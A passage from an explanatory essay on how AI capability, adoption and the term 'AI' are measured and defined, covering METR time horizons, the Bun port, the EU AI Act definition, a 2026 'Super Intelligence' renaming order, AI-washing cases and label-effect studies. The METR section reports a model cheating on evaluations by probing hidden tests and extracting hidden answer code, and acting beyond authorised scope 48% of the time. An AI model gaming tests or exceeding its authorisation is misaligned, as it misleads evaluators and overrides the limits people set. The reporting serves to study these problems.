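Neither test is a representative sample of work in the economy. The RLI includes only projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening, so multimedia work is overrepresented. It also excludes jobs that require talking to the client. GDPval covers more occupations but leaves out much of what happens between tasks.

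Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

GPT-5.2 could compete with professionals on written tasks in dozens of occupations without retraining, which doesn't fit the claim that a language model is narrow in the way a retinal scanner is. But the model could not produce a usable animation, so its high average across many office tasks was a poor guide to how well it would do other work.

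### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, tries to express a model's ability as a length of time. It gives the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is based on how long a person would need, so a model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for ten hours.

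A simple curve of this kind is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of two hours or less, so an employer could not safely leave it to do a full day's work.

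The method assumes that longer tasks are harder. This is reasonable for programming, but the RLI results show that it doesn't hold for freelance work in general. A horizon of ten hours is therefore little help in predicting whether a model can make an animation that would take a person ten hours.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

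Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the researchers discard the four attempts that involved cheating. METR's real results varied even more depending on how cheating was counted.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
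|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A person would need more than five years of full-time work to reach 11,400 hours. The interval is wide because discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

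METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work a user asks for. However, a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure could be too low. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Agents tested in 2026 also acted outside the scope that people had authorised. In a test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while its successor never did. A system that does "only what its designers programmed" can therefore still do things they did not intend.

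### A successful port and two unanswered research questions

Outside a test, people can choose work that suits a model and help it along the way. In July 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner described using AI agents to move Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it. He had considered that impractical because users would have seen no improvement in the meantime.

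The new language, Rust, makes programmers follow rules about how long each piece of data stays valid in memory, so that the compiler can catch certain errors. Zig leaves more of this to the programmer, so a line-by-line translation isn't enough. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) praises Sumner for preparing a porting guide and an analysis of these data lifetimes, then trying the method on three files before going further. This work went far beyond asking a chatbot to rewrite Bun in Rust, and Sumner deserves much of the credit for the result.

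There is outside evidence that the Rust version of Bun works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that this version was already running on millions of devices.

But the case also shows the limits of self-reported successes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. His employer sells the model whose success he describes. His account may still be accurate, and readers can check parts of it, as Willison did. But it doesn't show how often similar projects fail, because people are less likely to publish their failures. It also doesn't show how much time the agents saved, since no team did the same port by hand and the one-year figure is only an estimate. A less experienced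 engineer might also have got much worse results from the same agents.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a trial that avoids some of these problems. The researchers gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

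The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are far too few to establish a failure rate. The researchers chose these graders because they consider ordinary peer review overstretched and too dependent on chance. However, the graders knew their own findings, so they may have been hard on a different approach.

Agents did a great deal of competent programming in both cases, so the results conflict less than they seem to. In the port, the old version of Bun already defined what the new one had to do, so Sumner could compare the two. AlphaEvolve similarly did well when people had written an evaluator to identify good answers. The research agents had to decide which experiments were worth running and whether the results answered the question. Current agents seem to be weakest when nobody has supplied a way to check their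 work. This limitation affects many subjects, whereas MYCIN was confined to one.

### How many firms use AI?

The number of AI users depends on how one defines use. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks about their recent use of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that, until October 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms had used AI "in producing goods or services". A shop that used a chatbot to write advertisements or organise its tax records could truthfully have answered no. The research group EIG reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

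In November, the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure rose to 17.3%. Under the old question, the figure had been rising by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, which would have added about half a point over two months. Nearly all of the seven-point jump therefore probably came from the new wording. The Federal Reserve (2026) marks the change in a note to its chart. Without such a note, the two figures would appear to show AI use almost doubling in two months.

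*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) estimates that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32% of workers, a higher share because large firms are more likely to use AI. Some of those workers may not have used AI themselves.

Adoption then grew slowly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to May. These figures don't show whether a firm used AI to draft one email or to run its warehouse. They also depend on what the respondent counts as AI. The old question gave machine learning as an example, but a firm may not know that its accounting software uses machine learning to flag unusual payments.

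## Historical and legal records of the name

The results of a survey of AI use depend on what respondents think AI is, and seventy years of documents show that this has changed often. Grant applicants, university departments, lawmakers and regulators have all had to decide what to call AI or what to include in it. Their records are mostly evidence about whether the name misleads people, and are poor evidence of how broad any system's abilities are. They are relevant to where a system's behaviour comes from only because some lawmakers have included that question in their definitions.

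### A name for a grant proposal

In a proposal dated 31 August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth College the following year. They based the project on the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

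Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term even then. The applicants planned to work on programming languages, the complexity of calculations, artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves, and they needed a name that would cover all of these and appeal to a funder. They also wanted to keep their distance from cybernetics, the field Norbert Wiener founded. Nautilus (2026) explains that cybernetics emphasised analog feedback, while McCarthy was interested in reasoning and logical deduction. The motive was also partly personal, as Willison (2024) shows in *It’s OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* by quoting McCarthy's 1988 recollection that he wanted to avoid having either "to accept Norbert (not Robert) Wiener as a guru" or to argue with him.

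A name chosen to win a grant can still fit, so none of this shows that the name was wrong. The list of topics is more useful evidence, since it included neural networks and self-improvement. Learning also comes first in the conjecture. The people who named the field did not separate machine learning from AI, as people do now when they say that a product is "only machine learning" and therefore not AI.

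The conjecture itself fits today's systems less well, because it suggests that someone must describe an ability precisely before a machine can reproduce it. MYCIN's developers worked roughly that way. But Claude learned in training to choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, without anyone describing how.

### Rival names and the retreat to "machine learning"

In Britain the main alternative was "machine intelligence", the subject Turing had studied. The University of Edinburgh opened a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966, but by 1974 it had become the Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Nautilus, McCarthy later said he thought "machine intelligence" was the better choice.

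Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred the name "complex information processing", which they used in a 1956 paper to cover learning, problem-solving and pattern recognition. It would probably have raised fewer hopes. Simon later acknowledged that it could not compete with McCarthy's more vivid "artificial intelligence". Newell also came to accept McCarthy's name, and predicted that it would "grow to become exactly what its field comes to mean".

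Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, worried that "artificial" made the research sound phony. The word can mean man-made, as in artificial light, or fake, as in an artificial smile. Samuel's 1959 paper had "machine learning" in its title, but "learning" is also a word for something people do, so critics who use that term to avoid overstating the machine's abilities are still describing it in human terms. "Learning" does have the advantage that Tom Mitchell gave it a working definition, improvement with experience at some task, which a program of a few lines can plainly meet.

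Funders have cut support for the field more than once, and researchers call these periods AI winters. Bender traces the first cuts to official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973, which both found great enthusiasm but disappointing results. Another winter followed the boom in expert systems in the 1980s. Companies had sold programs like MYCIN to many industries, but these were brittle and expensive to maintain, and the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. The term "AI" became awkward to use in grant applications. The *New York Times* reported in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided it for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

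The work continued under other names, often "machine learning". Calling this a "retreat" is a slight exaggeration, because many people were already working under those names. Bender dates the main machine learning conference to 1980, well before the boom ended, and the main American association of AI researchers never dropped "Artificial Intelligence" from its name.

Willison remembers that five to ten years before he wrote, people who built products with these techniques still avoided the term "AI" and said "machine learning" or "deep learning" instead. He thinks "AI" came back because language models felt a little closer to the AI of science fiction. Developers trained neural networks by gradient descent throughout this period, but their name for the result changed with fashion, so the label is a poor guide to the technique.

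### The AI effect and McDermott's warning

People also tend to stop calling something AI once it works. This is part of the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the effect in *Machines Who Think*, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. Researchers treated it for decades as a central problem of AI, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people concluded that the machine was only doing fast search.

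AI researchers complain that people unfairly change the test for intelligence once a machine passes it, and sometimes they are right. But people can also have good reasons to drop a test. Many had chosen chess because they assumed that anything able to play it well could think well about other things. Deep Blue played chess well but couldn't do anything else, which showed that chess had been a poor test of general ability. It is harder to make this argument about a language model that does translation, law and programming with one set of parameters. Someone who dismisses each of these as "just computation" after a machine manages it should say in advance what would count as general ability, because otherwise no result could count against the claim that AI is narrow.

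In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about the opposite mistake of naming parts of their programs after mental abilities, a habit he called "wishful mnemonics". McDermott argued that programmers who name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND have assumed what they were supposed to show. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether they could still convince themselves or anyone else that it implemented some part of understanding. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that Newell and Simon's program should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

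McDermott's test still works. An "attention" layer in a transformer takes a weighted sum of information from other positions in the text, and engineers would lose nothing by calling it that. A "reasoning model" is trained to write out long working before it answers. Experiments like those with the Tower of Hanoi are needed to test whether it reasons, since its name is not evidence that it does. Some labels do pass McDermott's test. Anthropic researchers labelled part of a model's activity "Texas", but if they had called it G0034, swapping out that activity would still have changed the model's answer in the way they predicted.

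### The case against the name

Bender objects that the term "AI" covers unrelated systems, and she argues that nobody can define it. It could apply to any system that can do something previously only people could do, or only to a system that can do anything people can do. Definitions that avoid naming particular technologies tend to rely on human intelligence, which she considers an ill-defined concept with roots in race science. She also thinks that researchers who speak earnestly of thinking machines benefit from audiences' familiarity with science fiction, such as Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot".

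Bender's objection to the single word is strongest for products. A hospital that buys "an AI" to read retinal photographs learns almost nothing from the name, and might wrongly assume that the same software could read an X-ray. The objection is weaker for the technology, which now includes more than separate purpose-built systems. It is also weak for the field, which Bender describes as a research field with its own conferences and journals. Medicine also covers very different things, such as vaccines, hip replacements and talking therapies, and nobody thinks they are one thing. However, medical treatments are rarely advertised as using "medicine" in the way that products are advertised as using "AI".

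The statistician and machine learning researcher Michael Jordan makes a different case in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. When his wife was pregnant, an ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist told them that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. Jordan traced the statistics to a British study done about ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that some of the spots were noise that the new machine could pick up. When he told the geneticist, she said that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived.

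That mistake came from applying old data to a new instrument, and imitating human thought would not have prevented it. Jordan fears that the term AI draws attention to imitating people and away from building systems that keep track of where their data came from. In the retinal-camera experiments by D'Amour's team, copies of a network that did equally well on familiar cameras performed differently on an unfamiliar one, which supports his concern. Jordan suggests "intelligence augmentation" and "intelligent infrastructure" for much of the current work, but both terms keep a form of "intelligence", the word that other critics most want to drop.

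Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, called the term "misleading—maybe even a little dangerous" in the *New Yorker* in 2023, as quoted by the philosopher David Gunkel. Lanier wants us to think of AI as a tool, not a creature. He sees a language model as a new way of combining what many people have written, and thinks it should be possible to trace its output back to them. This is the weaker version of the claim about origins, that behaviour comes from ingredients people supplied. It is accurate about the text, and a good reason to credit the people who wrote it. But Lanier's description is incomplete, because nobody would have learned from the text's origins that a model adds numbers by two separate paths.

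### The case for keeping it

Willison grants the critics a good deal. He accepts that language models aren't intelligent in the way humans are, and that "spicy autocomplete" is a fairly good analogy for many of them. He argues that we nevertheless need a common word in order to discuss what these systems can do, and that this one is already widely understood. When he wrote about "large language models" instead, he found that he had to define the term every time. (He soon decided that the post was clumsily written and published a follow-up, but the argument is a common one.)

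Willison suggested correcting expectations from science fiction by telling people that ChatGPT "isn't AGI". In January 2024, he thought nobody would dispute this. Two years later, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They may be wrong, but the disclaimer can no longer be treated as undisputed.

He also quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks that many marketers and executives use the term *because* lay people misunderstand it. Investors hear "AI" and expect enormous profits, and users expect it to solve their problems. But Lefkowitz thinks much of the deception is unintentional. When customers, journalists and competitors all say "AI", a company that insists on saying "machine learning" faces a constant struggle. This seems right, so we can infer little about any one company's honesty from the spread of the term.

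A more basic defence is that a field's name need not describe its products. Geometry means "measuring the earth", but the name misleads nobody when geometers work in eleven dimensions. Newell made a version of this defence when he predicted that the name would come to mean whatever the field did. But few English speakers hear the Greek words in "geometry", while everybody knows what it means to call a colleague intelligent. The defence therefore depends on how people understand the phrase "artificial intelligence", which we can test with experiments but not with etymology.

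The alternatives have problems too. The writer Ted Chiang has suggested "applied statistics". Bender has encouraged the use of SALAMI (Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences), a joking name from the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli that is meant to discourage people from asking whether such systems have feelings. Gunkel points out that neither name fits systems that reason with symbols and hand-written rules, such as MYCIN. He would rather revive Wiener's "cybernetics", which people can apply to a thermostat without wondering whether it thinks. But "cybernetics" covers thermostats, animals and chatbots, so it is even more open than "AI" to Bender's main objection, that the term lumps together unrelated things.

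It is probably better to keep "AI" for the field and describe products specifically, as the Georgetown researchers do. "Software that estimates the chance of diabetic eye disease from a photograph" is longer than "AI-powered eye screening", but a buyer can check it. Lawmakers have less freedom to be this specific, because a law that listed particular products would soon be out of date.

### Optimisation in the EU's definition

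The European Union's AI Act applies only to "AI systems", so its definition of the term determines which companies and public bodies have to comply. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission tried to explain this definition in the 64 numbered paragraphs of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

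The autonomy requirement excludes few systems. In paragraph 18, the Commission counts a system as autonomous enough if a person types something in and the system produces an output that nobody controlled or specified exactly. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, Sonia Cissé, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, objects that most programs run by themselves once someone has written them. A system does not have to keep learning after release or handle a broad range of tasks. Whether it qualifies as AI therefore depends almost entirely on what "infer" means.

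The Commission counts some uses of optimisation as AI and excludes others. In paragraph 24, it allows a system's objective to be the optimisation of a cost function, and adds that some objectives are implicit and may arise from the training data. In paragraph 39, it lists "expert systems and search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI. But in paragraph 42, it excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. It accepts that these systems can infer, but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Its examples of included and excluded systems show that this distinction is hard to follow.

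| System | Does it count as AI? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learns from data |
| Learned model of clouds that speeds up a weather simulation | No | It feeds estimates into an established physics model |
| Learned model that helps share out a satellite's power and bandwidth | No | It performs about as well as established methods |
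| Chess program with look-ahead and a hand-written scoring formula | No | It applies predefined rules without learning from data |
| Forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | No | A basic statistical rule can do as well |

One could try to reconcile these by purpose. Paragraph 45 suggests that the exclusion is for learning that makes a calculation more efficient, rather than learning that changes how a system makes decisions. This explains the cloud example, because established physics still produces the forecast. It explains the satellite example much less well, because dividing up power and bandwidth is itself a decision that affects users. The Commission therefore needs other reasons. One is that the system performs no better than established methods, and another is that people may have used it "in consolidated manner for many years".

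The last of these turns the AI effect into legal guidance. If long use indicates that something isn't AI, today's systems could stop counting as AI once they have been in use long enough. This has already happened to the chess program, whose exclusion also conflicts with paragraph 39, because looking ahead through possible moves is clearly a search method. Samuel's draughts program used the same kind of look-ahead but learned its scoring weights, so by the Commission's reasoning it would presumably count as AI. MYCIN would count even though people wrote all its rules. Yet in paragraph 55 the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to distinguish them from those that are AI.

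Conventus Law finds it odd to exclude optimisation when "many AI tools are inherently just solving optimisation problems". Of the examples on the list, the sceptic's phrase, "machine learning applied to optimisation", best fits the weather and satellite systems, which the Commission excludes. The phrase fits chatbots much less well, though they clearly count as AI.

### A borderline case in a benefits office

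The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, criticised these passages when the Commission first published them in February 2025. The Commission kept them in the July text. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) focuses on paragraph 42's example of logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

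Suppose a benefits office uses logistic regression to decide which applicants to investigate. It counts how often an applicant's income changed in the past year (c) and records whether a document is missing (m, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). A program has fitted the following formula to several thousand past cases:

z = −3 + 0.8c + 1.5m

probability of ineligibility = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The office investigates anyone with a probability above 0.5. An applicant whose income changed twice and who left out one document has a z of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52, so the office investigates. If the same applicant had sent the document, z would be −1.4 and the probability 0.20, and the office would pay without investigating.

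On the wording of the law, this is an AI system, because a program derived the formula from data and the output is a prediction about a person that affects whether they get money. The argument against is that paragraph 42 names logistic regression as a traditional method, and that people have used it for many years. However, the sentence in that paragraph could exclude either the regression itself or only software that helps to calculate a regression faster.

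ICCL reads the exclusion more narrowly. It argues that regression is excluded only when it is used to improve an optimisation method, and that a system that decides people's benefits falls under the other half of paragraph 45, which concerns changes to "decision making models". Recital 12 of the Act supports this, because it says that a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning *or* modelling, so any one of the three should suffice. ICCL calls the argument from long use bizarre, and also objects to paragraph 49, which excludes systems because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. The Commission's examples under that heading are averages, such as a shop's mean daily sales. The benefits formula isn't much like them, because it uses each applicant's circumstances.

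ICCL's reading seems the better one, and the choice matters considerably because the Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. A benefits office can do a great deal of harm with a simple system that uses only two variables. This counts against Cissé's suggestion in Conventus Law that the vague boundary may not matter much in practice because systems sophisticated enough for the most regulated uses will often clearly be AI.

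If two experienced officials had chosen −3, 0.8 and 1.5 themselves, with no program fitting the formula, every applicant would still get the same result. But under recital 12 the law should not cover systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons", so this version would probably fall outside it (unless someone argued that the officials had built a very small expert system). Its legal status in this case depends on where its behaviour comes from, not on how well the formula works or how much it can do.

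### "Super intelligence" in the United States

American federal law already had a definition of AI, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. It resembles the European definition but refers to "human-defined objectives", whereas the European one also allows implicit objectives. A literal reading of that phrase would be hard to apply to the program that learned to run to the right in CoinRun when its designers wanted it to reach the coin.

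On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an order that kept this definition but changed the term it defines. The order, which Hindustan Times published in full, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies need not alter existing regulations or contracts.

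Trump's stated reason for the change is that today's leading systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name, and do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". On the morning of the signing, according to MeriTalk, he said, "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." Hindustan Times attributes the change to a branding problem, citing a Quinnipiac poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

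Something can be both artificial and powerful, as a floodlight is. A more serious problem is that Trump's reason concerns the most capable systems, but the order gives the new name to everything the old definition covered, including a program that can only grade photographs of the retina. This is an extreme case of Bender's complaint about using one grand word for unrelated products, because the most capable products are used to justify the name for all of them. Trump had earlier invited his followers to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, but none of these names describes what the technology does.

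"Superintelligence" also had a meaning already. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass people at every intellectual activity, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised "superintelligence" for the same hypothetical level of ability. A professor of computer science argues against the change in Nautilus, which also reports that Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, compared it to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". Russell added that if the new name caught on, it would lose its meaning, because AI systems are not superhuman in all relevant respects.

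Few people outside the federal government have adopted the new terms. The next day, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his state to keep using "AI". Most large technology companies have also kept the old term, although Elon Musk announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Inside the government, the Food and Drug Administration began using the new terms in its public communications on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK. The agency's list of AI devices consists mostly of software for reading medical images.

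The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed wording for a new federal definition. No report of the proposal had appeared by early December, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the adviser may have delivered it privately. The law firm considers this the one part of the order that could matter to companies later. For now, the order puts no duties on private parties and has no penalties. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and broadening or narrowing it would change which products are covered by every law that relies on it.

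On the day of the deadline, Trump complained on social media that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026) reproduces the post, which said that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". Brit Hume, the channel's chief political analyst, replied that Americans are free to call the technology what they like and that no agency can make a name compulsory.

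There is good evidence that Trump said the SEC plans to mandate the term "super intelligence", but none yet that the SEC has acted on it. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the *Straits Times*, explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal procedure with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. The *Washington Post* found no formal change the next day, according to IBTimes UK, though the SEC had already held a discussion under the new name on 9 November.

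### AI washing

The SEC already takes action against AI washing, which means claiming that a product uses AI when it does not, or exaggerating how much it uses. In March 2024 the SEC announced its first two settlements over such claims, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings.

Delphia told clients that its AI used their data to predict which companies were about to do well, but the SEC found that the company did not have the machine learning capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found these claims false or misleading.

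Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website without human involvement. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of workers at a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

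| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI learned from clients' data to pick investments | It lacked the capabilities it described |
| Global Predictions | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false |
| Nate | AI completed customers' purchases | Contractors completed them |
| Presto Automation | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help |
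| DoNotPay | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether its chatbot matched a lawyer |

The SEC issued its finding about Presto in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission brought its case against DoNotPay in September 2024, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

These cases don't support the complaint that companies pass off mere machine learning as AI. The label "machine learning" would also have been false for Delphia, and Nate's customers were relying on people. The authorities didn't have to decide what AI is, because they could ask whether Delphia's software used the clients' data, or who had typed in an order.

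The DoNotPay case comes closest to the sceptic's worry, because the chatbot was real and the dispute was over what it could do. "Lawyer" implies someone who can handle a range of legal problems to a professional standard, and the company had no evidence that its product could. The Federal Trade Commission objected to the comparison with a human lawyer, and would have done so even if the company had never used the word AI.

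## Experiments and surveys on what the word leads people to expect

The companies accused of AI washing presumably expected the word "AI" to impress investors or customers. Critics of the name also think it impresses people, and object to it for that reason. Both expect a label effect, meaning that people's beliefs or behaviour change when only a system's name does. Researchers can test this by giving several groups of people the same description of a system but a different name for it. The results are evidence about whether the name misleads people, but not about how broad a system's abilities are or where its behaviour comes from.

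### Ten names for the same kind of system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran the cleanest test of this kind. In their first study, 397 English speakers, most of them in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms with no description of what the system did. They then rated statements about six of its properties from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements on human-likeness, for example, covered whether it had intentions, free will and emotions. The table gives the average scores for five of the terms.

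| Property | Artificial intelligence | Machine learning | Algorithm | Computer program | Sophisticated statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 2.39 | 2.09 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.93 |
| Competent | 4.01 | 3.69 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 3.44 |
| Complex | 3.76 | 3.79 | 3.66 | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| Controllable | 3.52 | 3.38 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.43 |
| Familiar | 2.98 | 2.79 | 3.26 | 3.80 | 2.29 |
| Tangible | 2.89 | 2.15 | 2.41 | 2.91 | 2.43 |

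"Artificial intelligence" scored highest of the ten terms for human-likeness, as critics of the name would expect. But its score of 2.39 was below the midpoint of 3, so participants on average disagreed that AI has anything like a mind. "Decision support system", a dry term with no link to science fiction, came second with 2.33.

The competence scores fit the critics' account less well, because people did not expect more of an AI than of an ordinary program. "Computer program" scored slightly higher than "artificial intelligence", and "computer" scored higher still, at 4.23. This scale is the closest the study came to measuring breadth, since it included statements about doing various tasks flexibly and adapting to changing situations.

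"Machine learning", the term many sceptics prefer, lowered expectations. Participants rated it 0.32 points below "artificial intelligence" for competence, or about 0.6 standard deviations, and 0.30 points below it for human-likeness. "Computer program" discouraged thoughts of a mind more than "machine learning" did, and participants found it more familiar and easier to control, but it did not lower expected competence.

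Across all ten terms, the name explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed and 36% in how tangible it seemed. It explained only 18% for competence, 14% for human-likeness and controllability, and 11% for complexity. The first two figures are high partly because the terms included "computer" and "robot", and people know what those look like.

The participants also judged how well the thing described by each term would do 13 tasks compared with a person. Their ratings for "artificial intelligence" did not differ significantly from those for any other term. The largest difference was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, whereas participants rated performance at predicting the weather 1.8 points higher than at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a person hid some of the effect, because it may have led participants to treat every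 term as "not a human". The study could also have missed differences of up to about a quarter of a point.

### The same decision under different names

The team's second study repeated a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee on trust in automated managers. The 622 participants read a short story about an employee. In one version, a decision-maker in a factory tells him which machine component to check, based on how often components have failed. In the other, a decision-maker at a call centre evaluates his work from the content and tone of his calls. The wording was the same within each version, except that the decision-maker was described either as a human manager or by one of six terms for a machine. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

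| Decision-maker | Trust when assigning maintenance | Trust when evaluating an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

People trusted a system to evaluate Chris least when it was called "artificial intelligence". Calling it an algorithm raised trust by about 0.6 points, and calling it a sophisticated statistical model raised it by 1.2. Calling it a computer program raised trust only slightly, and that difference could easily be chance. The statistical model label also had an unfair advantage, because "sophisticated" is a compliment.

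In the factory, the order was different, and the statistical model came last. So no name increases trust in every setting, and the task matters more than the name. Trust in AI was 2.5 points higher for assigning maintenance than for evaluating an employee.

Ratings of fairness followed much the same pattern. When AI evaluated Chris, people gave it 3.00 for fairness, compared with 3.74 for the algorithm and 4.05 for the statistical model. However, answers to a longer set of seven questions about the justice of the procedure showed no effect of the name. Each group had only 40 to 48 people, and the researchers made many comparisons. The difference in trust between "AI" and "algorithm" would arise by chance about once in 30 such comparisons, so it needs repeating, but the result for the statistical model is much firmer.

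Lee had found no significant difference in trust between a human manager and an algorithm for tasks like the one in the factory. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but not when they called it "artificial intelligence". They conclude that wording can determine whether one study appears to confirm another. The warning is reasonable, but wording can't be the whole explanation, because they also failed to reproduce Lee's result with her own term, "algorithm".

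Nobody in either study used a system or made a real decision. The paper appeared in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so people may well associate the same words with different things now.

### Why people may expect more and trust less

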